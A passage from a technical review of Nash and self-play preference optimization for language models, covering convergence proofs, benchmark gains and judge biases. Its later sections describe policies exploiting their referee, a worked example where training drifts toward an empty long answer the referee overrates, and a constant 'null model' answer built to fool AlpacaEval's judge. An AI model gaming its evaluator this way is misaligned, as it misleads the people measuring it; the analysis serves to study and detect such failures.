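In the cycle, $\pi^*$ gives each response probability one third. The three win rates against any policy average one half, so $P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t) = \tfrac12$ whatever the current policy is. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents:

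$$\log Z_t = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} \;\ge\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t} P(y \succ \pi_t) = \frac{\eta}{2}$$

The divergence therefore never decreases. If the policy gives every response some probability, each exact step increases the divergence unless all three win rates are equal, which happens only at the equilibrium. The step from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for example, raises it from about 0.070 to 0.072. Smaller steps slow the drift, since the increase is roughly proportional to $\eta^2$, but they don't reverse it.

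This also holds for games with more than three responses if they have a *full-support* equilibrium, one that gives every response a positive probability. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that every response in such a game ties with the equilibrium policy, so the Jensen argument applies unchanged.

If one response beats every other, however, the equilibrium policy always gives that response and wins more than half its comparisons with any other policy, so the second term on the right can outweigh the first. For example, if the response beats each rival at least 80% of the time, exact updates with $\eta = 0.5$ make the last policy converge to it. The difference between the average and the last policy therefore matters mainly when preferences contain cycles.

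### Stopping the drift with a reference policy

KL regularization counteracts the drift by pulling the policy towards a fixed reference. In Nash-MD, each round mixes the current policy with the reference and measures win rates against the mixture $\tilde\pi_t$. For the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ of the regularized game, exact rounds satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1 - \eta\beta)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

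The factor $1 - \eta\beta$ comes from the mixing, and $\eta^2/8$ is again Hoeffding's term. The full calculation also has the term $-\eta\,\big(P_\beta(\pi^*_\beta \succ \tilde\pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)$. This term can't be positive, because the equilibrium policy never loses to the mixture in the regularized game, so the bound still holds without it.

With a constant step size, the bound shrinks geometrically but levels off at $\eta/(8\beta)$. Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence in the regularized game as linear (geometric), but the constant-step bound supports this only up to a neighborhood of the equilibrium. If the steps shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the divergence after $T$ rounds is at most $1/(2\beta^2(T+1))$. This result applies to the final policy, so there is no need to store a mixture.

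The constants are again unfavorable at realistic settings. Munos and colleagues used $\beta = 0.008$ in their summary experiments, which makes the bound about $7{,}800/(T+1)$. They ran 10,000 gradient steps, and each step was only a noisy fraction of an exact round.

The regularized equilibrium also has no strong guarantee in the original game. Another policy $\pi$ can beat it at a rate of up to $\tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For the 300-token response with a log-probability of −153, the second term is 1.2 at $\beta = 0.008$, so the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible win rate. A smaller $\beta$ tightens the bound but slows convergence.

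### INPO and the cost of finding rare responses

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs mirror descent on the same regularized game. It measures win rates against the current policy instead of Nash-MD's mixture, so the exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

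INPO reaches this update through a squared loss on pairs. With $\eta$ as the step size, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{INPO}} = \left( h_t(y_w, y_l) - \frac{\eta}{2} \right)^2$$

$$h_t(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - (1-\eta\beta) \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} - \eta\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

The current policy generates both responses, and the referee picks the winner $y_w$. Every pair has the same target, $\eta/2$, although the exact update depends on win rates. As in IPO, averaging over many pairs recovers the win rates and gives the solution $h_t(y,y') = \eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]$, which is the exact update. INPO therefore needs only one verdict per pair, while SPPO must estimate a win rate for each response.

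Mirror descent can circle the equilibrium when regularization is weak relative to the step size. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the policies themselves converge to the regularized equilibrium under a suitable step-size schedule. The contraction factor is again $1 - \eta\beta$, but the added error term now depends on how far log-probabilities can move from the reference. INPO therefore does not need Nash-MD's mixture as an opponent.

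The same paper contains a negative result for the case where the algorithm must learn win rates from samples. Nan and colleagues note that most of the theory treats the game as fixed and known, whereas in actual training the algorithm has only the results of the comparisons it makes. They construct a game in which INPO, with a constant number of samples $n$ per round, stays a fixed distance from equilibrium for all $T$ rounds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whenever $4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$. The exponential grows from about 150 at $\beta = 0.05$ to about 72 billion at $\beta = 0.01$.

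The exponential reflects how strongly the equilibrium policy can favor responses that are rare under the reference policy. The equilibrium policy can multiply the reference's odds of one response against another by up to $e^{1/\beta}$, so a response too rare to appear in any sample from the reference can be the one it gives most of the time.

The construction is a worst case, so ordinary prompts may not behave this way, but it shows that sampling from the current policy is not always enough. This qualifies the DNO argument for on-policy data. The proposed method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization, trains a separate policy to look for poorly covered responses and removes the exponential dependence in theory.

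### Measuring win rates against the next policy

A regularized method can also reach the original equilibrium if its reference moves. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO), which Mingzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, approximately solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference (the "magnet"), and repeats.

The cycle calculation shows why this works. If $\pi_k$ is the current reference and $\pi_{k+1}$ the exact equilibrium of the game regularized towards it, then $\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_{k+1})/\beta}$. This has the form of the ordinary update, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. Repeating the calculation for the unregularized equilibrium $\pi^*$ gives

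$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The divergence now falls whenever the policy changes. However, the new policy appears on both sides of its own definition, so each stage requires an inner optimization.

Extragradient methods replace the inner optimization with a trial step. They measure win rates against the trial policy, then use those win rates to take the actual step from the starting policy. In the three-response cycle with $\eta = 1$, the trial step from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) leads to (0.514, 0.274, 0.212). Against this policy, $a$, $b$ and $c$ win at rates of 0.519, 0.409 and 0.572. Applying those rates to the starting policy gives about (0.510, 0.274, 0.215), and the divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.0702 to 0.0685, whereas it rose with the ordinary update.

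The duality gap still rises in this step, from 0.12 to 0.141. The gap can fluctuate even while a policy approaches equilibrium, so Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the KL divergence.

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) applies this two-step scheme to the regularized game. Each step is a single gradient update on a variant of the IPO loss, so EGPO has no inner optimization. It can reach a small duality gap in the original game with a correspondingly small $\beta$.

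Optimistic methods avoid the extra comparisons by taking the trial step with the win rates measured in the previous round, which assumes that the opponent has changed little since then. A 2025 method called ONPO applies optimistic mirror descent to language models and in theory needs fewer rounds than SPPO, but according to Chen and colleagues, its guarantee covers only the average policy.

Their own theorem covers optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which adds the trial step to the update used in SPPO and has no regularization. After a burn-in phase, the final policy's divergence from equilibrium shrinks geometrically. The result requires an equilibrium with full support and a step size below $1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the largest distance of any win probability from one half. Wei and colleagues (2020) had required a unique equilibrium and gave exponentially worse constants.

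The full-support condition is very restrictive for language. Every response must win half its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, so a single response that loses to all sensible answers, such as a string of random characters, breaks the condition. The guaranteed convergence speed also depends on $\varepsilon^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. In the three-response cycle $\varepsilon$ is 1/3, but with all two-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000, it is at most about one in a billion. Chen and colleagues believe their constants are not tight, and acknowledge that the result does not hold for every preference matrix. They also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that, even with two actions, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under a class of algorithms that includes OMWU.

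The table compares the guarantees. For SPPO, MPO, ONPO, EGPO and OMWU, it uses the rates that Chen and colleagues list. Each of these rates is the number of rounds needed to reach a duality gap of $\delta$ in the original game, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policy covered | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | $1/\delta^2$ rounds | Exact updates, $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
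| DNO (theoretical version) | Average | As SPPO if every round is exact | Realizability, coverage, bounded log-probability changes |
| Nash-MD | Last | Divergence of order $1/(\beta^2 T)$ from the regularized equilibrium | Exact win rates, shrinking steps |
| INPO | Last | Converges to the regularized equilibrium | Exact win rates, suitable step sizes, bounded log-probability changes |
| MPO | Last | $1/\delta^2$ rounds | Inner optimization in each round |
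| ONPO | Average | $1/\delta$ rounds | Inner optimization in each round |
| EGPO | Last | $1/\delta$ rounds | $\beta$ small enough for the target gap |
| OMWU | Last | $\log(1/\delta)$ rounds after burn-in | Full-support equilibrium |

Chen and colleagues also ran the algorithms on random preference matrices, with 10 responses for a policy stored as a table and 100 for a neural network. With the table, OMWU converged linearly, while the regularized methods stopped at a level set by $\beta$. SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge even after an extensive hyperparameter search. These three need an inner optimization, which Chen and colleagues limited to ten gradient steps because even then the methods took 3 to 10 times as long as the others. They lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

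### The premises in real training runs

The failures with ten inner steps are relevant to realizability because a network may be able to represent the exact update without training ever reaching it. SPPO's theorem assumes an exact fit with the true $\log Z$, but the experiments used a constant in its place and stopped after one pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression relies on an expressive model and on responses that cover the space well. Tsai and colleagues write that DNO-Prct does not have the theoretical algorithm's guarantees because it uses finite samples, numeric ratings, filtered pairs, replay and a single selected checkpoint.

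SPPO's step size is also far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. The bound for the average policy includes the term $\eta/8$, which reaches one half at $\eta = 4$, so above that value the bound rules out nothing, however many rounds training runs. The experiments used $\eta = 1000$. At that setting, an exact step would multiply the odds between two responses by $e^{100}$ if their win rates differed by 0.1. In the cycle, one such step from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would put almost all the probability on $c$ and raise the duality gap from 0.12 to 0.6.

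Exact updates with such a large step would still have some theoretical support, but from a different result. Multiplying the updates from all rounds together gives a new policy proportional to $\pi_1(y)\, e^{\eta T P(y \succ \bar\pi_T)}$. At $\eta = 1000$, this is close to a best response to $\bar\pi_T$, the average of all earlier policies, which makes the procedure close to fictitious play. The average policy in fictitious play is known to converge in games with finitely many options, but potentially very slowly. The actual SPPO runs changed the policy much less than these exact updates would, and no theorem covers the steps they took.

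The theorems also assume exact win rates, but SPPO estimates them from only five responses. If the referee's verdicts are near 0 or 1 and a response wins about half the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. In an exact step at $\eta = 1000$, an error of that size would change the response's probability by a factor of $e^{200}$ before rescaling. Random errors partly cancel over many small steps, but they have little chance to do so over SPPO's three large steps.

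The large step size also makes coverage harder. An exact update at $\eta = 1000$ would concentrate on the response with the highest win rate among all possible responses, and five samples are unlikely to include it. Rosset and colleagues expect $C_t$ to stay moderate because fine-tuning doesn't change a language model's behavior much. That is plausible for the policies that training actually produces, but policies that change so little are not the exact updates that the convergence theorem requires.

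The simplest mismatch between the theorems and the experiments may be the number of rounds. SPPO ran for three, and the original DNO-Prct experiments ran for three in the ablations and six in the largest run, as Tsai and colleagues note. Even with exact updates and the best step size, six rounds would give a meaningful bound only against opponents within a KL divergence of 3 from the starting model. The theorem also describes a mixture of policies, whereas SPPO's headline scores come from the third policy and DNO-Prct's from the best checkpoint.

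The methods may still improve a model, but the theorems justify only the direction of an idealized update. Any gains from the practical versions have to be shown by experiment.

Even a run that met every premise would converge only to an equilibrium under the supplied referee's preferences. Each proof takes the preference function $P$ as given, and no step relies on a connection between $P$ and human judgment. If a referee always preferred the longer of two responses, SPPO's theorem would still hold, and the average policy would converge to the longest responses that the length limit allows.

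## Benchmark gains and what they measure

Most of the experimental evidence for these methods comes from three chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges the answers in place of people.

### Three chat benchmarks and their judges

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 general instructions from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
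| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 difficult, mostly technical questions | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part questions in eight categories | None | GPT-4 | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 scores each comparison as the judge's estimated probability that people would prefer the policy's answer, so a 60% probability counts as 0.6 of a win. The raw win rate is the average of these scores over all prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, scores 50% by construction.

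Judges of this kind tend to favor long answers. The length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from the model, the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. The regression is then used to calculate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. On the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues reproduce, this correction reverses the order of two models. GPT-4's June 2023 version rises from 15.8% to 30.2%, while Snorkel's 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which writes long answers, falls from 30.2% to 26.4%.

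The main argument for trusting AlpacaEval is its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Rosset and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.93 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. This shows that AlpacaEval can generally separate strong models from weak ones, but it is much harder to separate two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model that score a few points apart. The correlation may also weaken once developers train a policy on verdicts that resemble the judge's, because the score can then rise through changes that human readers would not value.

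In MT-Bench, the judge explains its view of an answer and then rates it without comparing it to an opponent's. Rosset and colleagues point out that the judge gets no instructions on how a 7 differs from a 5. The ratings also leave out the judge's uncertainty, which AlpacaEval's probabilities include.

### The gains reported in 2024

Wu and colleagues trained two policies with SPPO for three rounds against PairRM, their small frozen referee:

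| Policy and score | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, LC win rate | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 12.6% | 18.7% | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, LC win rate | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |

The LC gains of 11.4 points for Mistral and 15.9 for Llama are far larger than the sampling error of up to about 1.7 points. The first round produced two thirds of the gain for Mistral and more than half of it for Llama. On MT-Bench, the Mistral policy scored below its starting point for two rounds, which Wu and colleagues could not explain. It finished 0.08 above its starting score. This difference is about 13 rating points in total across 160 graded answers, which is too little to count as an improvement.

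Wu and colleagues did not report Arena-Hard or MT-Bench scores for Llama. When *S-SPPO* tested the released policies in 2026, their scores over the three rounds fell from 31.0% to 30.1% to 29.8% on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.97 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. The 1.2-point drop on Arena-Hard, which the paper calls a severe performance collapse, is smaller than the sampling error of about two points for 500 questions. A more cautious reading is that the second and third rounds did not improve scores on either benchmark, although they added seven points on AlpacaEval.

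Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) raised the LC win rate of Orca-2.5, the Mistral-based starting policy, from 10.76% to 22.59% in three rounds on the UltraFeedback prompts. MT-Bench rose from 6.88 to 7.48. A larger run used about ten times as many prompts, split over six rounds:

| Score | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
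| LC win rate | 10.76% | 8.96% | 14.61% | 21.81% | 22.93% | 32.06% | 33.05% |
| Raw win rate | 6.99% | 10.67% | 16.94% | 26.74% | 29.08% | 34.98% | 34.38% |

After three rounds, the larger run was level with the smaller one in LC win rate, although each of its rounds used five times as many prompts. Most of its later advantage came from a nine-point jump in the fifth round. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the amount of data in each, but they did not test this thoroughly.

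The abstract of their paper claims an absolute gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, "even after controlling for response length". This compares the raw win rate before training with the length-controlled (LC) win rate afterwards. According to the caption of the paper's results table, the gain is 22.3 points in LC win rate and 27.4 in raw win rate. *S-SPPO* makes the same mistake when it says that its method doubled Mistral's LC win rate from 14.72%, which is the raw figure.

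The choice of starting checkpoint also makes the gain look larger. Supervised fine-tuning of Orca-2.5 lasted three epochs, but DNO started from the checkpoint after the first. The finished Orca-2.5 had an LC win rate of 15.90% without any preference training, so the gain over the model that a developer would otherwise have used is about 17 points.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) reports the highest score of the three original papers. INPO started from a version of Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a tournament of eleven comparisons selected the best and the worst. After three rounds, the LC win rate had risen from 16.0% to 42.6%, Arena-Hard from 10.2% to 37.8%, and MT-Bench from 7.52 to 8.43. Part of this gain reflects the early starting point. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3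 8B has an LC win rate of 24.8% in the same table, so ordinary post-training would have produced about a third of the LC win rate gain.

The same table gives a reason not to take AlpacaEval as a general ranking of models. The INPO policy scores two points above Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval but 23 points below it on Arena-Hard.

### An independent replication

Besides their ablations, Tsai and colleagues ran the full DNO-Prct procedure on two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an early Mistral 7B Instruct. Their paper appeared in 2026, but the experiments date from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o, again both referee and teacher, also judged the AlpacaEval answers, and each policy faced two opponents, GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Their LC win rates are therefore not comparable with those in the earlier papers:

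| Policy and opponent | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o | 31.71% | 39.01% | 41.57% | 45.32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4 | 49.64% | 61.44% | 64.87% | 70.18% |
| Mistral 7B against GPT-4o | 6.77% | 9.94% | 13.62% | 18.44% |
| Mistral 7B against GPT-4 | 18.40% | 33.62% | 38.67% | 38.20% |

The replication confirms that the procedure raises judge-based scores on models other than Orca-2.5. Offline DPO, trained on UltraFeedback's existing responses, reached only 37.02% and 7.05% against GPT-4o. The gain depends on the opponent, though. For Llama, the gain was 13.6 points against GPT-4o and 20.5 against GPT-4, and offline DPO beat the first two DNO rounds when GPT-4 was the opponent.

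The trained Llama policy also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has nearly nine times as many parameters and reached 41.40% against GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues don't treat this as evidence for the algorithm, pointing out that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO with no game or reference policy, had already ranked above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the public leaderboard.

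In a second set of runs, open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as the referee. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as referee, the Llama policy's LC win rate against GPT-4o rose to 40.13%, a gain 62% as large as the original. With Mistral Large, the Mistral policy reached 16.30%, a gain 82% as large as the original. The Llama policy's raw win rate was 47.45% with the open-weight referee and 48.26% with GPT-4o, so the open-weight referee kept about 94% of the raw gain. Nearly all of its disadvantage appears only after the length adjustment. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the rating step does not require a proprietary model. They don't extend this conclusion to the whole procedure, because they did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

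Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Two learning rates were tried at the start of each experiment, and the better one was kept. This choice changed the win rate against GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. If the learning rate was chosen using the same benchmark as the reported results, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

Tsai and colleagues' SPPO baseline ended at 31.28%, slightly below the untrained model's 31.71%, and online DPO ended at 29.92%. They tuned both methods only by choosing between two learning rates, so they draw no conclusion about either. The results do show how easily a competing method can look ineffective when it is under-tuned.

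### One model, several scores

Comparing scores from different papers is risky, even when they use the same benchmark. Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, has an LC win rate of 22.92% in Wu and colleagues' paper, 24.8% in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, 28.31% in *S-SPPO* and 28.61% in Nan and colleagues' paper. All four papers report using a version of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Nan and colleagues measured 34.83% when they used the smaller GPT-4o mini instead.

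The other benchmarks vary in the same way. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports that the untrained model scores 21.2% on Arena-Hard and 7.97 on MT-Bench. Nan and colleagues, who used GPT-4o mini as the judge for both, report 36.4% and 6.64. Changing the judge raised the Arena-Hard score by 15 points and lowered the MT-Bench score by more than one point out of ten, although differences in how the model generated its answers may account for part of this.

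The scores of trained policies also change when they are re-evaluated. *S-SPPO* generated new answers from the released SPPO policies and scored them with a different judge setting. The Llama policy's LC win rate rose from the published 38.77% to 44.79%, and the Mistral policy's from 28.53% to 34.90%. The new answers were also slightly longer. SPPO's Llama policy is about four points behind INPO's 42.6% on the published scores, but about two points ahead on the new score. Neither comparison shows which method is better, because the two policies had different starting points and referees.

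Score differences within one paper are more reliable than differences between papers, because the judge and prompts stay the same. For Mistral, however, even the measured gain from SPPO depends on the judge setting, with 11.4 points in the original evaluation and 16.1 in the later one.

### Do game-based losses beat iterative DPO?

Training on a referee's preferences over several rounds would probably improve these scores with almost any reasonable loss. To attribute gains to the game-based loss, researchers have to compare it with iterative DPO using the same starting model, prompts and referee.

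Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterative DPO and iterative IPO on Mistral. Their implementation of iterative DPO peaked at an LC win rate of 24.23% in the second round and fell to 22.30% in the third. Iterative IPO peaked at 23.78% in the first round and ended at 20.06%. SPPO reached 28.53%, well above both. However, Snorkel's iterative-DPO policy reached 26.39% with the same base model, prompts and referee, which is only 2.1 points below SPPO in LC win rate and 0.8 points below it in raw win rate. The two implementations of iterative DPO differ by 4.1 LC points after three rounds, about twice SPPO's lead over the better one.

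*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports a much larger advantage and compares two kinds of referee, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model.

| Method | Referee | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
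| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

With the preference model, INPO beats iterative DPO by 14 LC points. It still leads by 9.3 points when both methods use a reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than the ability to handle such cycles, although the paper presents its results as support for general preferences. One candidate is INPO's finite target for each pair, which DPO's loss lacks.

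Replacing the reward model with the preference model adds another five LC points for INPO but almost nothing for iterative DPO. This doesn't show that cyclic preferences matter either, because the paper cites evidence that the preference model is more accurate than the reward model on a standard test, and more accurate judgments would help even if people's preferences were perfectly consistent.

Nan and colleagues provide the best-controlled recent comparison. In 2026 they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with INPO and with XPO, a reward-based variant of iterative DPO with an exploration bonus. They repeated every configuration three times. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, INPO's LC win rate averaged 45.8% and XPO's 40.8%, each with a standard deviation of about half a point. INPO also led on Arena-Hard, by 50.8% to 45.3%, while the difference on MT-Bench was small. The referee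 was a reward model that scores individual responses, so its preferences again could not be cyclic. The methods used the same number of prompts and rounds but different amounts of compute.

The same experiments show that INPO's results depend heavily on tuning. When Nan and colleagues made its step size eight times as large, with a weaker KL penalty, its LC win rate fell to 26.8% and its Arena-Hard score to 17.7%. Every run with these settings scored below the untrained model on every benchmark. The 19-point difference in LC win rate between the two INPO settings is nearly four times INPO's lead over XPO.

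There is less evidence for a comparison with SimPO. Tsai and colleagues cite the 44.7% LC that SimPO's developers reported for Llama 3 8B Instruct. That is higher than SPPO's published 38.77% from the same starting model and almost identical to the 44.79% in the later evaluation. Because the scores come from separate evaluations, they don't establish which method is stronger, but they also don't suggest that reaching this level requires solving a game. Tsai and colleagues did not run SimPO themselves, and the main comparison by Nan and colleagues includes neither SimPO nor plain iterative DPO.

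The experiments support a moderate claim for INPO, which has beaten a DPO-type method in two separate studies, one of them with repeated runs. SPPO's advantage over a good implementation of iterative DPO is no larger than the difference that another training run or judge could produce. DNO's experiments can't show whether it improves on DPO, because its practical version already uses DPO's loss.

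### When the judge has also taught the policy

In the DNO experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates during training, supplied the opponent's answers on AlpacaEval and judged the results. A policy could therefore gain by giving better answers or by adopting habits of style and content that GPT-4 Turbo uses itself and scores highly, and the benchmark cannot separate the two. Rosset and colleagues print examples in which later policies handle misleading questions more carefully and organize their answers better, but these were hand-picked and are too few to show how much of the gain comes from better answers.

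Li and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related effect they call *preference leakage*, in which a judge gives higher marks to a student model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Tsai and colleagues report that the average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the student, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family.

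This applies to the replication, where GPT-4o had all four roles. In each round, its answers won in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs. Tsai and colleagues warn that part of the measured gain may reflect similarity to GPT-4o, which also did the scoring. They add that the leakage scores come from other settings, so one can't simply subtract 24% from their results. Using the older GPT-4 as the opponent doesn't fix this, because GPT-4o is still the judge.

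The runs with open-weight referees offer a partial check. Llama's LC gain against GPT-4o fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points when GPT-4o no longer scored the candidates. The 5.2-point difference could be because GPT-4o was a more accurate referee, or because training on its scores fitted the policy to GPT-4o's own preferences. The remaining 8.4 points could also include leakage, because GPT-4o may still have written the teacher's answers.

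SPPO and INPO are less exposed to leakage from a teacher, since neither trains on answers written by the judge. Their gains are the best evidence that such leakage does not explain the improvement for the whole family. However, SPPO's referee, PairRM, is not fully independent of the judge, because its training data include UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. SPPO's policies therefore learned indirectly from GPT-4's ratings before GPT-4 Turbo judged them.

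Direct overlap between training and test prompts seems to be a minor problem. Tsai and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and found 13 of them word for word, at most 1.6%. They did not search for near-duplicates.

The judge's weaknesses are a more serious concern. Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a "null model" that answers every prompt with the same text, designed to mislead the judge. Despite the length adjustment, it achieved an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about twice that of INPO's policy. A high LC win rate is therefore not enough to show that a model's answers are good, or even that they respond to the prompt.

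The self-play policies did not necessarily learn to exploit the same weakness. The null model's text came from a deliberate attack, and training against PairRM gives a policy no direct signal about what misleads GPT-4 Turbo. The risk is greater for DNO, whose referee and judge are the same model, although the scoring instructions used in training differ from the benchmark's. Tsai and colleagues regard high LC win rates, including their own 70.18% against GPT-4, as evidence of preference under one judge "rather than of quality in general".

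These benchmarks were still in use in 2026. *S-SPPO*, presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, calls them widely recognized and bases its main claims on them, and Nan and colleagues report all three. But the standard opponents on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard date from 2023, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that even GPT-4o is no longer a frontier judge. They say the most important additions to their own study would be a judge from outside the GPT family, an independent benchmark, comparisons at equal length and tests for lost abilities. They also note that they collected no human preferences. Wu and colleagues describe human evaluation as the standard for quality, but chose GPT-4 because human judgments are harder to scale and reproduce.

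## Signs that policies exploit the referee

A policy *exploits* its referee when training raises the policy's scores from the referee without a matching rise in human preference for its responses, which the referee is meant to measure. Exploitation requires no intent, because the update makes winning responses more likely even when they win through the referee's mistakes.

A rise in the referee's rating of a policy is harder to see in self-play than in RLHF, where a developer can plot the average reward. A policy that plays against itself wins exactly half its comparisons in every round, however much it has changed. To see a rise, the developer has to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, such as the starting policy, on prompts outside the training set.

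Other problems produce similar symptoms:

| Problem | Referee's verdict on new prompts | Outside judge's verdict | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of an error that only the referee makes | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| Exploitation of a bias that the judge shares | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| General loss of skill | May rise | Falls on tests of that skill | Falls on tasks that need it |
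| Overfitting to the training prompts | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |

If the referee and the judge both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write at length scores higher with both, and only people or a judge with different biases can reveal the problem. A policy can also lose skills without any error by the referee, since preference training may weaken abilities that the training prompts rarely require. An overfitted policy improves only on its training prompts, so even the referee's scores don't rise on other prompts.

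### A perfect solver with a flawed referee

A better game-solving algorithm does not stop a policy from exploiting the referee. Suppose that people and the referee agree on all three pairs in the earlier 0.8 cycle of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that we add a long response $d$ with little content. The referee prefers $d$ to each of the others with probability 0.6, but people prefer it with probability only 0.3.

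Under the referee, $d$ beats every alternative, so the only equilibrium is to always answer $d$, which has a duality gap of zero. Under human preferences, each of the other responses beats $d$ 70% of the time, so the same policy has a gap of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The equilibrium under human preferences gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability one third each and never uses $d$.

Suppose the initial policy gives $d$ a probability of 1% and makes the other three responses equally likely. When $d$ has probability $q$, its win rate against the policy is $0.6 - 0.1q$, and each other response's is $0.5 - 0.1q$. The difference is always 0.1, so with $\eta = 1$ each exact update multiplies the odds of $d$ by $e^{0.1}$. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about $10 \ln 99 \approx 46$ updates.

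| Exact updates | Share of $d$ | Gap under referee | Gap under people | Win rate over starting policy, referee | Win rate over starting policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.198 | 0.004 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 23 | 9% | 0.182 | 0.037 | 50.8% | 48.4% |
| 46 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.200 | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| 69 | 91% | 0.018 | 0.364 | 59.0% | 32.0% |
| 92 | 99% | 0.002 | 0.396 | 59.8% | 30.4% |

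Every update makes the policy worse for people as it brings the policy closer to the referee's equilibrium. A faster solver would only reach $d$ sooner. At SPPO's setting of $\eta = 1000$, a single exact update would put almost all the probability on $d$.

### How much a referee's errors can cost

The damage has a limit if the referee is never far wrong. Write $P$ for the referee's preference function and $H$ for the human one, and suppose that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair of responses. A win rate between two policies is an average over pairs, so it also differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between $P$ and $H$. For any policy $\pi$, it follows that

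$$\max_{\pi'} H(\pi' \succ \pi) \le \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) + \varepsilon, \qquad \min_{\pi'} H(\pi \succ \pi') \ge \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') - \varepsilon$$

The duality gap is the maximum minus the minimum. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

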